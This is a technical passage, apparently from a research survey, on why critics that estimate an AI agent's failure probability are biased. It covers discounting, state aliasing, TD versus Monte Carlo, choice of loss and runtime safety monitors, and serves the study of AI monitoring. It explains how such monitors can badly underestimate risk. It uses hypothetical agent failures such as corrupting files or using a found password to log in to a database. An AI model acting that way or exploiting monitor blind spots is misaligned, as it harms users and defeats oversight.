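More runs and well-placed restarts make a critic less noisy, but if it solves the wrong equation or its inputs leave out something important, it still converges to a wrong value. When failures are rare, that value can be dozens of times too low or too high.

### Discounting

Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.00001 at each step, finishes safely with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. Its failure probability is 0.00001/0.01001, or about 0.0010. A critic with a discount factor of 0.99 instead solves

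$$v=0.99\,(0.00001+0.98999\,v),$$

which gives about 0.0005, half the true value.

A discount has the same effect as ending each run at random. Cheikhi and Russo treat discounted problems as a special case in which every step has a chance $1-\gamma$ of being the last. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that, for safety critics, the discounted value is exactly the probability of no violation before this imaginary ending. In the example, the imaginary ending and the real one each have a 1% chance at each step, so about half of all failures would come after the imaginary ending and not be counted.

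If the risk of failure is the same at every step and runs last $L$ steps on average, a critic with discount factor $\gamma$ estimates roughly $1/(1+(1-\gamma)L)$ of the true failure probability. With $\gamma = 0.999$, its estimate is about 91% of the true value when runs average 100 steps, but only 9% when they average 10,000.

Discounting also shrinks late failures more than early ones, as the first section showed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a discounted chance of reaching a safe target counts each success at step $T$ as only $\gamma^T$ of a success. The same weighting can make a failure critic rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent fails in 1 run in 1,000, always at step 10, and another fails in 1 run in 500, always at step 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted risks are about 0.0009 and 0.0003, so the second agent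 appears to have a third of the first's risk although it fails twice as often.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses discounted values to guarantee that simulated robots reach a target safely with a required probability. Discounting can only underestimate the probability of success, so the error is cautious. If a critic predicts failure instead, discounting makes it underestimate the probability of failure, and the agent looks safer than it is. Subtracting a discounted success probability from 1 gives a cautious estimate of the failure probability, but in the example above that estimate is about 0.5, while the true value is 0.001.

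Pan and colleagues undo the shrinkage by dividing by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, which are usually plentiful. Correcting a failure critic would require the average over failed runs, and a developer with enough failed runs to estimate it could probably have counted the failures directly.

### Missing end states

One reason to discount is to guarantee that the Bellman equation has only one solution. Without discounting, it can have many if a run never reaches a marked ending.

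*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the first state, one action leads to a goal with value 1, and another leads to a dead end where the agent stays forever. The equation for the dead end is $V=V$, which any number satisfies. If the solver returns 2, the dead end looks better than the goal.

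A software agent might do the same by checking forever whether a server has replied. Each TD update then compares the waiting state's estimate with itself, so the estimate never changes from its initial value. If a tenth of runs end up waiting forever and that value was 0.5, the estimated failure probability at the start of a run stays 0.05 too high. Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct solution to the undiscounted equation is the only one once the values in all such dead ends are fixed at zero, but the developer has to recognise the dead ends first.

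Forgetting to mark safe finishes has a larger effect. In the two-state example with $p=b=1/2$, suppose the safe finish is an ordinary state with an unknown value $c$. The solutions are then

$$u(A)=\frac{1+2c}{3},\qquad u(B)=\frac{2+c}{3}.$$

Only $c=0$ gives the true values of 1/3 and 2/3, but the equation fits the data equally well at $c=1$, which gives a failure probability of 1 from both states.

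Fontanari and colleagues tested this case with a neural network. They trained a critic for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop to a target without falling. In this version they marked falls but not arrivals. They then classified a state as safe if the predicted chance of success was at least 99%.

The critic classified every state as unsafe. Complete runs showed that 74.6% of the tested states were below the 99% threshold, but 23.6% were above it, and the runs were inconclusive for the rest. The proposed explanation is that falls were the only outside signal, so they could shift the predictions in only one direction. The critic's answer may be right for a robot that hops forever, but a developer can't use it to identify which states are safe enough to finish the task.

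The method worked much better with arrivals marked as well. Fontanari and colleagues tested it on Hopper and on a drone race, with 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states per task. They compared it with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. On Hopper, the probabilistic critic raised almost no false alarms and typically missed fewer dangerous states than the worst-case method. In the drone race, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer dangerous states than the worst-case method at the standard thresholds.

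These tests took four million runs per system, but they check only whether the critic puts each state on the correct side of a 1% failure probability. A critic that predicts 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100,000 would pass.

In a further test, a more careful controller took over from a fast one whenever the critic's predicted chance of success fell below 99%. At the noise level used in training, this raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%, still short of 99%. Fontanari and colleagues think the shortfall probably arose because the fast controller reached states unlike those in the training data.

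A bootstrapped critic can avoid the bias that a time limit causes in a count of failures. If a run is cut off at step 500, the critic can use its own prediction for the last state in place of a final outcome. The bias returns if the developer labels the cut-off as a safe finish.

Limiting the length of each subtask also gives a unique solution without discounting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a short subtask, such as driving to the next intersection, will stay safe until it ends. The paper proves that if no subtask can last more than $N$ steps, the equation has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly from any initial guess reaches that solution in at most $N$ rounds. If only an explicit limit stops a loop, the state has to include the number of steps left. Each prediction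 also covers only the current subtask, so a developer still has to combine predictions to get the risk of a whole task.

### States that look alike

The critic in the first section gave A and B the same prediction because its input didn't show whether the agent had the permission. Researchers call this state aliasing.

Suppose a critic's summary of an agent's state is "has write access, all tests pass". In 99% of the runs that arrive there, the agent has understood its instructions and later fails with probability 0.0001. In the other 1% it has misread them and later fails with probability 0.05. The summary doesn't record the misreading, so the critic converges to the average:

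$$0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.05\approx0.0006.$$

This is six times too high for the first group and about 80 times too low for the second. It is still correct on average across arrivals, so it is good enough for a developer who needs only the overall rate. But a monitor can't use it to decide which dangerous runs to stop, because every run gets the same score.

Restarts from rare, risky states, which the previous section recommended, can spoil the average too. If half of the restarts in this example come from runs with a misreading, the pooled value becomes

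$$0.5\times0.0001+0.5\times0.05\approx0.025,$$

which is some 40 times too high for an average arrival. With a state description that separates the two groups, the same restarts would be harmless, because changing how often each group appears would not change either group's value.

The developer can correct the average by weighting each restart from the misreading group by 0.02 and each of the others by 1.98. This requires knowing which group each restart belongs to, and if the developer knows that, adding it to the critic's input is usually better. If nobody can tell the groups apart, the developer can restart from a random sample of ordinary arrivals, which preserves the 99-to-1 mix but yields little data on the dangerous group.

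Bootstrapping also carries the error back to earlier states that the critic can distinguish. Suppose the misreadings all happen on one kind of task, which the critic can recognise at the start. Counting failures on that task gives a failure rate of 0.05. A one-step TD critic gives 0.0006, because it learns the value of the start from the value of the later summary state, where the two groups are mixed.

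### Critics that cannot represent the true values

Aliasing forces a critic to give some states the same prediction. Other critics, such as a linear critic with only a few features, are less restricted, but if no choice of weights reproduces the true values, some error remains even with unlimited data. The size of that error depends on the training method.

Monte Carlo regression fits the critic to the final outcomes of complete runs. With squared error and a record for every visit, it converges to the function with the smallest mean squared error over the states that runs visit, among those the critic can represent. TD converges to a different function, one that stays the same when each prediction is replaced by the average prediction for the next state and the critic is refitted as closely as possible to those averages.

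With $p=b=1/2$, the critic that must give A and B the same number converges to 1/3 with TD, as before, and to 4/9 with Monte Carlo regression. The Monte Carlo value has the smaller mean squared error over all visits, but the TD value is exactly right at A, where every run starts. The value with the smallest average error is therefore not necessarily the best estimate of the number a developer wants.

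John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 how far the TD solution can be from the truth, a result set out by Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*. Let $V$ be the true value function, $V_{\text{fit}}$ the best fit, and $V_{\text{TD}}$ the TD solution. Measure distances by the root mean squared difference over the states that the agent visits in the long run. One discounted Bellman step shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and finding the closest representable function never increases it. So $V_{\text{TD}}$ is at most $\gamma$ times as far from $V_{\text{fit}}$ as it is from $V$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

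$$\|V_{\text{TD}}-V\|^2=\|V_{\text{TD}}-V_{\text{fit}}\|^2+\|V_{\text{fit}}-V\|^2\le\gamma^2\|V_{\text{TD}}-V\|^2+\|V_{\text{fit}}-V\|^2,$$

and therefore

$$\|V_{\text{TD}}-V\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|V_{\text{fit}}-V\|.$$

The factor is 2.3 for $\gamma=0.9$, 7.1 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 71 for $\gamma=0.9999$. At $\gamma=1$ the Bellman step is no longer guaranteed to shrink errors, so the bound no longer limits the critic's error. Lowering $\gamma$ tightens the bound but makes the critic estimate a quantity further from the failure probability.

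The bound is only an upper limit, and TD often does better, but its error can grow with the length of a run. Suppose the critic can tell runs with a misreading from runs without one for the first 99 steps, but not at step 100, just before the outcome. Monte Carlo regression is exactly right for the first 99 steps. A one-step TD critic copies the mixed value from step 100 back through all the earlier steps, so it is equally wrong at all 100. Its root mean squared error is 10 times that of the best fit, which is wrong only at step 100.

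*The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) defines the approximation factor as the ratio between a method's error and the best possible error. It proves that, for linear critics of discounted values, LSTD's factor is within a constant of the best achievable in many settings where the data come from a different distribution of states. Solving the equations another way would therefore often not help much, but better features or looking further ahead before bootstrapping might. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) shows that a multi-step TD method with a suitable look-ahead comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible accuracy from one long run, counting both sampling noise and the limits of the features.

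### Looking further ahead

TD($\lambda$) trains a critic to match a weighted average of its own predictions one step later, two steps later, and so on, together with the actual outcome. The predictions get weights $1-\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on until the run ends, and the outcome gets the remaining weight. If the run is long enough, the average look-ahead is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which is 20 steps for $\lambda=0.95$ and 100 steps for $\lambda=0.99$.

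In the earlier example, the agent misreads its instructions on one kind of task. The critic can recognise this task at the start, but the run then passes through 50 states that look the same as in other runs before it fails or finishes. In the target for the start, the outcome gets a weight of $\lambda^{50}$ and the mixed value of 0.0006 gets the rest. The true value is 0.05, and runs of this task make up 1% of the log. The table shows the value the critic converges to and its typical (root mean squared) error when the log contains 10 or 1,000 of these runs.

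| $\lambda$ | Value with unlimited data | Typical error, 10 runs | Typical error, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.95 | 0.0044 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.007 |
| 1 (Monte Carlo) | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

With 10 runs, the most accurate $\lambda$ is about 0.98, because looking further ahead adds more error from noise than it removes from bias. With 1,000 runs, relying almost entirely on outcomes is more accurate. A $\lambda$ that works well in a small test can therefore be a bad choice for a large one. In either case, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 barely improves accuracy.

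Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, found the same abrupt pattern in a control problem that can be solved exactly. An agent tries to keep a number near zero while a second number, which it can't see, keeps changing the first. The critic's features can represent the true value function perfectly. Yet when the agent uses its best available controller, one-step TD estimates the curvature of the value function (how steeply penalties rise as the first number moves away from zero) as 16.7, when the correct value is 1.11.

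This happens because the hidden number keeps pushing the visible one in the same direction for some time. On average, these pushes cancel the agent's corrections, so the visible number seems to drift almost freely and stay large once it is large. The critic has no feature for the hidden number, so it fits this persistence using the visible number and greatly overestimates how bad it is for that number to be far from zero.

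An agent that learns from this critic corrects much too strongly and settles on a controller whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best one available. The excess cost hardly changes up to $\lambda=0.95$, then falls to about 1% by $\lambda=0.99$. The right $\lambda$ depends on the hidden number's correlation time, which measures how long its influence lasts. At $\lambda=0.97$ the excess is 29.6% in the standard version of the problem, but only 3.9% if that correlation decays twice as fast. Across nine versions, the excess had halved once the look-ahead was about two to three and a half times the correlation time.

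Gözel also trained neural networks on the problem. Showing them the last 32 observations instead of only the current one made little difference, even though those observations contain information about the hidden number. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.99 removed most of the excess cost. This evidence comes from one small environment and one learning algorithm. The exact calculation covers only the bias, not the extra noise from a longer look-ahead, and it measures the cost of a controller instead of a failure probability.

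Safety critics for humanoid robots show the other side of the trade-off. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict the worst moment still to come, such as a fall. They measured how often the critics classified a state as safe when the robot later became unsafe, and compared several values of $\lambda$ with an older, discounted one-step method.

| Method | Missed unsafe states, simulated walking | Missed unsafe states, real robot |
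|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.99$ | 0.21% | 20.31% |
| $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.38% | 20.31% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 31.91% | 18.77% |
| $\lambda=0$ | 47.42% | 31.80% |
| Discounted one-step method | 49.31% | 45.21% |

In simulation the longest look-ahead was by far the best. On the real robot it lost this advantage, and $\lambda=0.5$ missed slightly fewer unsafe states. Chen and colleagues suspect that a long look-ahead relies on the future being predictable, which it isn't with a real robot's noisy sensors. The simulation results probably overstate the limiting bias of one-step methods. Each critic had only 2,000 training steps, and with one-step targets, information about a fall moves back only one step per update, so further training might close part of the gap.

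A developer can look for aliasing by training critics with two different values of $\lambda$ and comparing their predictions, as *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes. If the state description contains everything relevant, both critics converge to the same values, so a lasting difference shows that something is missing. In the misreading example, the predictions at the start would be 0.0006 for $\lambda=0$ and 0.05 for $\lambda=1$. But the test would miss the aliasing if the two kinds of run looked the same from the first step, because both critics would then predict 0.0006 everywhere. And when failures are very rare, the critic with $\lambda=1$ is as noisy as a count of failures, so a real difference may be hard to detect.

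### Squared error and tiny probabilities

Many critics, including those of Fontanari and colleagues and Ascari and colleagues, minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the target, which hardly penalises errors among small probabilities. If the true failure probability is 0.001 and the critic predicts 0.00001, the prediction is a hundred times too low, but the error adds only about 0.000001 to the average loss. Predicting 0.45 when the truth is 0.5 hardly matters in practice, but it adds 0.0025, about 2,500 times as much.

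The usual alternative is log loss, or cross-entropy. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With log loss, the hundredfold underestimate adds 0.0036 to the average loss and the mistake at 0.5 adds 0.0050, so the two count about equally.

If the critic stores a separate estimate for every state, squared error and log loss lead to the same estimates. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that both losses are then minimized by the average of the observed targets. The choice of loss matters when the critic can't fit every state at once, because squared error then favors accuracy on large probabilities over accuracy on small ones.

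For example, suppose an agent can hold zero, one or two risky permissions, equally often, and fails with probability 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1. The straight line with the smallest squared error predicts −0.016, 0.034 and 0.084. These predictions are roughly right for two permissions, about 34 times the true probability for one, and negative for none. The root mean squared error is only 0.023, so a developer who checks only that error might be satisfied. A logistic model, in which the log-odds rather than the probability is linear in the number of permissions, fits all three values closely when trained with log loss.

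Theory supports switching from squared error to log loss, though mostly for choosing actions rather than estimating probabilities. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the standard guarantee for squared error depends on the amount of data but not on the lowest achievable cost. Log loss allows a guarantee that tightens as that cost approaches zero, which is the relevant case when an agent rarely fails. *Switching the Loss* proves a similar guarantee for decisions made over many steps, and in its experiments log loss needed fewer samples on tasks where the best policy reliably reached the goal.

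The practical gain from using log loss instead of squared error depends on how restricted the critic is. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to balance a pole from 45 separately collected data sets. It performed better with log loss when the critic had a coarse set of features. With a richer set, it performed about equally well with either loss but learned faster with log loss.

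## Do these patterns hold when the agent is a language model?

Counting failures works the same way for a language model as for any other agent. Whether the patterns for critics hold depends on how much of the run the state description includes. If the state is the whole transcript, loops can't bias the critic, but separate runs never merge into a shared state, so the critic can't pool data across them. A shorter description lets runs merge again, but it also brings back aliasing, where different situations are treated as the same state. In language-model training, critics trained on final outcomes have mostly done better than bootstrapped ones, while bootstrapping has had more success with robots.

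### The transcript as a tree

A transcript only grows, so a run can't return to an earlier one, even if the agent reopens the same file. Each transcript also has just one possible predecessor, the same text without its last step, so the chain is a tree. All runs of a task start from the same instructions, separate as soon as the agent or one of its tools produces different text, and never reach the same transcript again.

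Transcripts form a tree, which has no loops, so LSTD with one table entry per transcript is unbiased at every transcript in the log, even for discounted risks and for the number of violations. Without discounting, its estimate for each transcript is the fraction of runs passing through it that failed. Monte Carlo gives the same estimate, because a run can reach a later transcript only through the earlier ones. Cheikhi and Russo's pooling coefficient is therefore 1 everywhere, and the critic needs as many runs as Monte Carlo.

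That fraction usually comes from one run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs seldom share more than the opening of a task. The estimate for almost any later transcript is therefore 0 or 1. TD(0) does even worse with such a table, because if all estimates start equal, one pass through the log changes only the estimate for the last transcript before each outcome.

A developer can get several outcomes for a late transcript by saving it and repeatedly restarting the agent from it. Otherwise, the only way to learn from other runs is to use a neural network, which can give similar predictions for similar transcripts. This also pools outcomes across runs, but transcripts with similar predictions may not carry the same risk.

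### Shorter descriptions of the state

Many agents and critics don't use the full transcript. Some developers use context compaction, which replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains phone-operating agents that see only a sliding window of recent interactions. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a game-playing agent only the current position, because hundreds of earlier moves could overflow the model's context. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025), the critic's state is an embedding, a list of numbers computed inside the language model at the latest token. Different histories can lead to the same summary, window or position, or to very similar embeddings, so runs can once again merge and loop.

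For example, an agent might try to open a file and get an error because another program has locked it. It retries up to three times. Each retry works with probability 1/2, and the run then finishes safely. If all three retries return errors, the agent deletes the lock with probability 0.08, which corrupts the file and counts as a failure. Otherwise it gives up safely. The probability that the run ends in failure is therefore 1% after the first error, 2% after the second, 4% after the third and 8% after the fourth.

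Suppose 100 different tasks run into this lock and the developer has 100 runs of each. Suppose also that runs of the same task always use the same wording, which favors using the full transcript as the state description. The table shows the estimate after the fourth error under three state descriptions. The true value is 8%.

| State description | Value with unlimited data | Relative error with 10,000 runs |
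|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 8% | 96% |
| Number of errors so far | 8% | 10% |
| "The last call returned an error" | 1% | far too low, whatever the noise |

With full transcripts, only about 12 runs of each task reach the fourth error, and on average one of them fails. An estimate that counts the errors but ignores the task can pool about 1,250 such runs, so it is much more precise.

The last description merges too much, since it treats all four errors as one state with a loop. A typical set of 800 runs contains 1,500 errors, of which 700 lead to another error, 8 to failure and 792 to a safe finish. The Bellman equation is then $1500\,v=700\,v+8$, so the estimated probability of failure, $v$, is 1%. That is correct after the first error, where the runs start, but the true value is eight times as high after the fourth error, when a monitor most needs to step in. With the loop, LSTD is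 also biased again for discounted risks and for counts of violations.

The middle description works only because all 100 tasks carry the same risk. If the agent is more likely to delete locks on a test server than on a live database, the pooled 8% is wrong for both.

What the agent can see also matters. If compaction leaves the agent only "the last call returned an error", it can't behave differently after the fourth error than after the first. A critic that uses the same summary then loses no information about the agent's choices, though it may lose information about the outside world, such as how long the other program has held the lock. In the number puzzle 2048, one of Yu and colleagues' games, the board contains everything that affects the future, so dropping the history is harmless. On a phone, the screen and the sliding window may no longer show that the agent deleted a file twenty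 steps ago.

### Critics in language-model training

Most of the evidence on critics for language models comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The critic predicts the expected reward from each unfinished answer, and the training algorithm uses these predictions to estimate which tokens (words or parts of words) helped. These studies concern success rates during training, not rare failures. The model keeps changing while the critic learns, and researchers often judge the critic by the model's final performance.

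Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, compared training a critic on the final reward with training it on bootstrapped TD($\lambda$) targets ($\lambda=0.99$). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100%. Training the critic on the final reward made learning faster and more stable.

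Each step here is a single token, so a $\lambda$ of 0.99 gives an average look-ahead of only 100 tokens. For a prediction made 1,000 tokens before the end, the outcome has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The critic's own later predictions make up nearly all of the target, whereas Monte Carlo would use only the outcome.

This also makes explained variance, a common check, misleading. It measures how much of the variation in the targets the critic accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, explained variance against the bootstrapped targets quickly approached 1 while the model's training remained unstable.

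A useless critic can achieve the same. Suppose it gives each 5,000-token answer a random number between 0 and 1 and predicts that number at every token. Half the answers are correct, independently of the random numbers. With $\lambda=0.99$, the targets are almost identical to the predictions except near the end of each answer, so the explained variance is about 0.96. The explained variance measured against the actual outcomes is −0.33, worse than always predicting the average. A developer should therefore test a failure critic against final outcomes, even if its training targets were bootstrapped.

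Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of target only in this small test. In their main comparison, on 40,300 problems, both the new critic and the older one it beat learned from final outcomes. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) also sets $\lambda=1$ throughout and advises against lower values in language-model training because they introduce bias. It does not test lower values, so its choice shows what practitioners prefer but adds no further evidence.

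Their own experiments address a different weakness: a critic may lack information or be unable to work it out. They gave the critic facts withheld from the model, such as the correct answer to a reasoning problem or the completed grid of a Sudoku. In a programming task, they gave it three other answers to the same problem and their rewards. All runs used a model with 4 billion parameters. In all four settings, training with the better-informed critic earned more reward than training with an ordinary critic. On the programming task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than replacing the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same problem, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the task's success rate from a small sample.

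The gain was largest for Sudoku. The puzzle already determines its solution, so the completed grid adds no information in principle, but it lets the critic judge a move without solving the puzzle. Developers who test agents can similarly tell the critic which file is confidential or which email is a trap, without telling the agent.

Critics trained on final outcomes can also be inaccurate. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a critic this way while a 4-billion-parameter model learned mathematics. They then restarted the model many times from intermediate points of its answers and measured how often it succeeded. These success rates often jumped sharply from one point to the next while the critic's predictions hardly moved, which they call value flattening. The critic used $\lambda=1$, so bootstrapping can't be the cause.

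One explanation they offer is that every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. For predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with average $\bar v$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation within an answer. With unlimited data, an ideal critic would still learn the true success probabilities, because they minimise the expected loss. But the data form a tree, and nearly every transcript in the log belongs to only one run. A network that memorised the log could therefore bring the loss almost to zero by predicting each run's outcome from start to finish, with no variation within the run.

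The tree can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also found flattening in FrozenLake, a grid game in which positions recur. The player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, so the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal before a hole. The critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew, with the training settings held fixed. In language models, neighbouring tokens also follow nearly the same text, so their training updates largely repeat each other.

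During standard training, the critic became better at separating correct from incorrect answers, but its predictions varied less within each answer. In a failure critic, this flattening would hide the step at which the risk jumps, even if the critic could tell which runs were likely to fail. Training the critic on only three well-separated points in each answer is meant to counter this. Compared with the standard critic, it reduced the squared error within answers by 36% when the answer was 30% complete, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

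### Interrupted and expensive runs

When a run is interrupted, a critic's prediction can stand in for the missing outcome. Beechey and colleagues tried this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight phone tasks, where system crashes and similar problems sometimes interrupted runs. The model learned faster and reached a higher final success rate when they assumed no future reward after the interruption than when they used the critic's prediction. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic bias may be safer than an unreliable prediction. For the same reason, their system waits for runs to finish before learning from them.

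Assigning interrupted runs a value of zero is pessimistic only when the critic predicts success. When the critic predicts failure, zero is optimistic because it counts every interrupted run as safe. The experiment measured how well the agent learned, so it doesn't show which treatment gives more accurate values.

The labels in that experiment came from another language model, which agreed with human judges on about 90% of 296 runs. The labels were accurate enough to train an agent on tasks with moderate success rates, but an error rate of 10% would hide a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

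Complete rollouts avoid the critic's errors but take time. Yu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model needs 3 to 6 seconds per move, so a 500-move game takes 25 to 50 minutes. They instead estimate a position's value by having a program play random moves from it. In the game 2048, the program can complete more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds.

The averages have very little noise, but they estimate how a random player would do. Adding them to two standard algorithms still improved results in 2048 and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. During this stage of training, the average score in 2048 rose from 3,335 to 4,504, and the average number of boxes in place in Sokoban rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The estimates help if positions that are good for a random player also tend to be good for the model.

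The same shortcut would not work for estimating a failure rate. A program that picks actions at random would hardly ever find a password and then use it to log in to a database, while a capable agent might do so regularly. More random rollouts would only estimate the random program's failure rate more precisely. A developer who saves money by running a smaller model in place of the real one would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

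### The case for bootstrapping

Long tasks give the strongest reason to bootstrap. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, considers a task that the model fails if it gets any one of a series of choices wrong. The chance of success from a given point is the product of the probabilities of getting each remaining choice right, and the number of rollouts needed to estimate it grows as one over that product. If each choice is right 90% of the time, a run with 50 choices left succeeds about once in 194 tries, and a run with 100 left succeeds about once in 38,000. Restarting from the current point doesn't help, because each new run still has to get through all the remaining choices.

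A critic can avoid this exponential cost by learning the logarithm of the value. If $p_j$ is the chance of making choice $j$ correctly, then

$$\log V(s_j)=\log p_j+\log V(s_{j+1}).$$

Each step adds one moderate number, no matter how small the product becomes. A critic that learns ordinary values would have to distinguish between numbers very close to zero. The same mathematics applies when a rare failure, not success, requires a long series of steps.

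The critic's error must be small relative to the value it estimates, and small relative errors compound. If the estimate for every step is 1% too high, the product over 100 steps is about 2.7 times the true value. Li predicts that log-value critics have an advantage on long tasks but reports no experiments that test this.

The argument also assumes that other runs have provided evidence about state $s_{j+1}$. In the example, every successful run passes through the same states, but in a tree of transcripts the next state is a new text, so earlier data can inform its estimate only if a network generalises. Ordinary runs also rarely reach the late states, so the developer would need to restart runs from them.

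Training a critic with squared error on the logarithms can also bias its estimates when the next state is uncertain. Suppose an agent is equally likely to move to a state with a failure probability of 0.1 or to one with 0.0001. The correct value is the average, about 0.05, but the critic converges to the average logarithm, which corresponds to about 0.003, or one sixteenth of the true value. Li's example avoids this bias because all but one of the possible next states have value zero and are left out of the equation. A critic that predicts log-odds and learns with log loss generally doesn't have this bias, and its training is still sensitive to errors in small probabilities.

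The best experimental support for bootstrapping comes from robots. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict during a run whether a robot would complete its task. The robots were controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At each step, one version of the critic learned from the run's final outcome, and the other from its own prediction at the next step. They repeated the comparison on 21 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

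The table shows results for a recurrent network (one that carries memory from step to step) on tasks left out of its training. LIBERO is a simulation, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes, so lower is better. The ranking score is the percent chance that the critic rates a randomly chosen successful run above a failed one.

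| Robot model and setting | Brier score, final outcomes | Brier score, TD | Ranking score, final outcomes | Ranking score, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65.0 | 82.9 |

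TD gave the better Brier score in five of the six settings but improved the ranking in only three. On the Franka arm, where half of the recorded runs failed, the critic trained on final outcomes did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score 0.25. With a simpler network that has no memory, TD improved the Brier score in five settings but made the ranking worse in all six.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the TD critics minimized squared error and the others minimized log loss. The data sets were also small, with 532 runs for WidowX and 780 for Franka. With so few outcomes, bootstrapping may reduce noise by more than it adds bias, as it did for small logs in the earlier example with different values of $\lambda$. And since many of these runs failed, the results provide little evidence about failures that occur once in thousands of runs.

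### Ranking risky runs and estimating a rate

A critic can rank runs well and still give very inaccurate probabilities. If a developer divides all of a critic's predictions by 100, the ranking stays the same, but every estimated failure rate becomes a hundred times lower. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so dividing the predictions doesn't change it.

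Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The training data were 7,636 steps from agents answering research questions, each labelled with the final outcome of its run. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Even after a standard correction for overconfidence, predicted failure probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points, depending on the agent. That error might be acceptable for an agent that fails half the time, but it is far too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

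The good ranking did not prevent failures either. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On a set of multi-step questions, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rates of two other models fell by up to about seven percentage points. The interventions rescued some failing runs but also caused failures in runs that would have succeeded.

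Let $p$ be the failure rate without interventions, $r$ the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and $d$ the share of successful runs that they spoil. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a trial with 50 simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so interventions could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and interventions did help. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that even perfect predictions would have added only four to eight points.

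If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, interventions that rescued every failing run would raise its success rate only if they spoiled fewer than about 1 in 10,000 good runs. This comparison treats all failures as equally bad. An interrupted task usually does less harm than a deleted database, so a safety monitor can be worth using even if it spoils many more good runs than that.

Predictions can be more useful if the system uses them before the agent acts. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used a simulator to try several possible robot movements and chose the one their critic rated highest. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO by 15%, but the method requires an accurate simulator.

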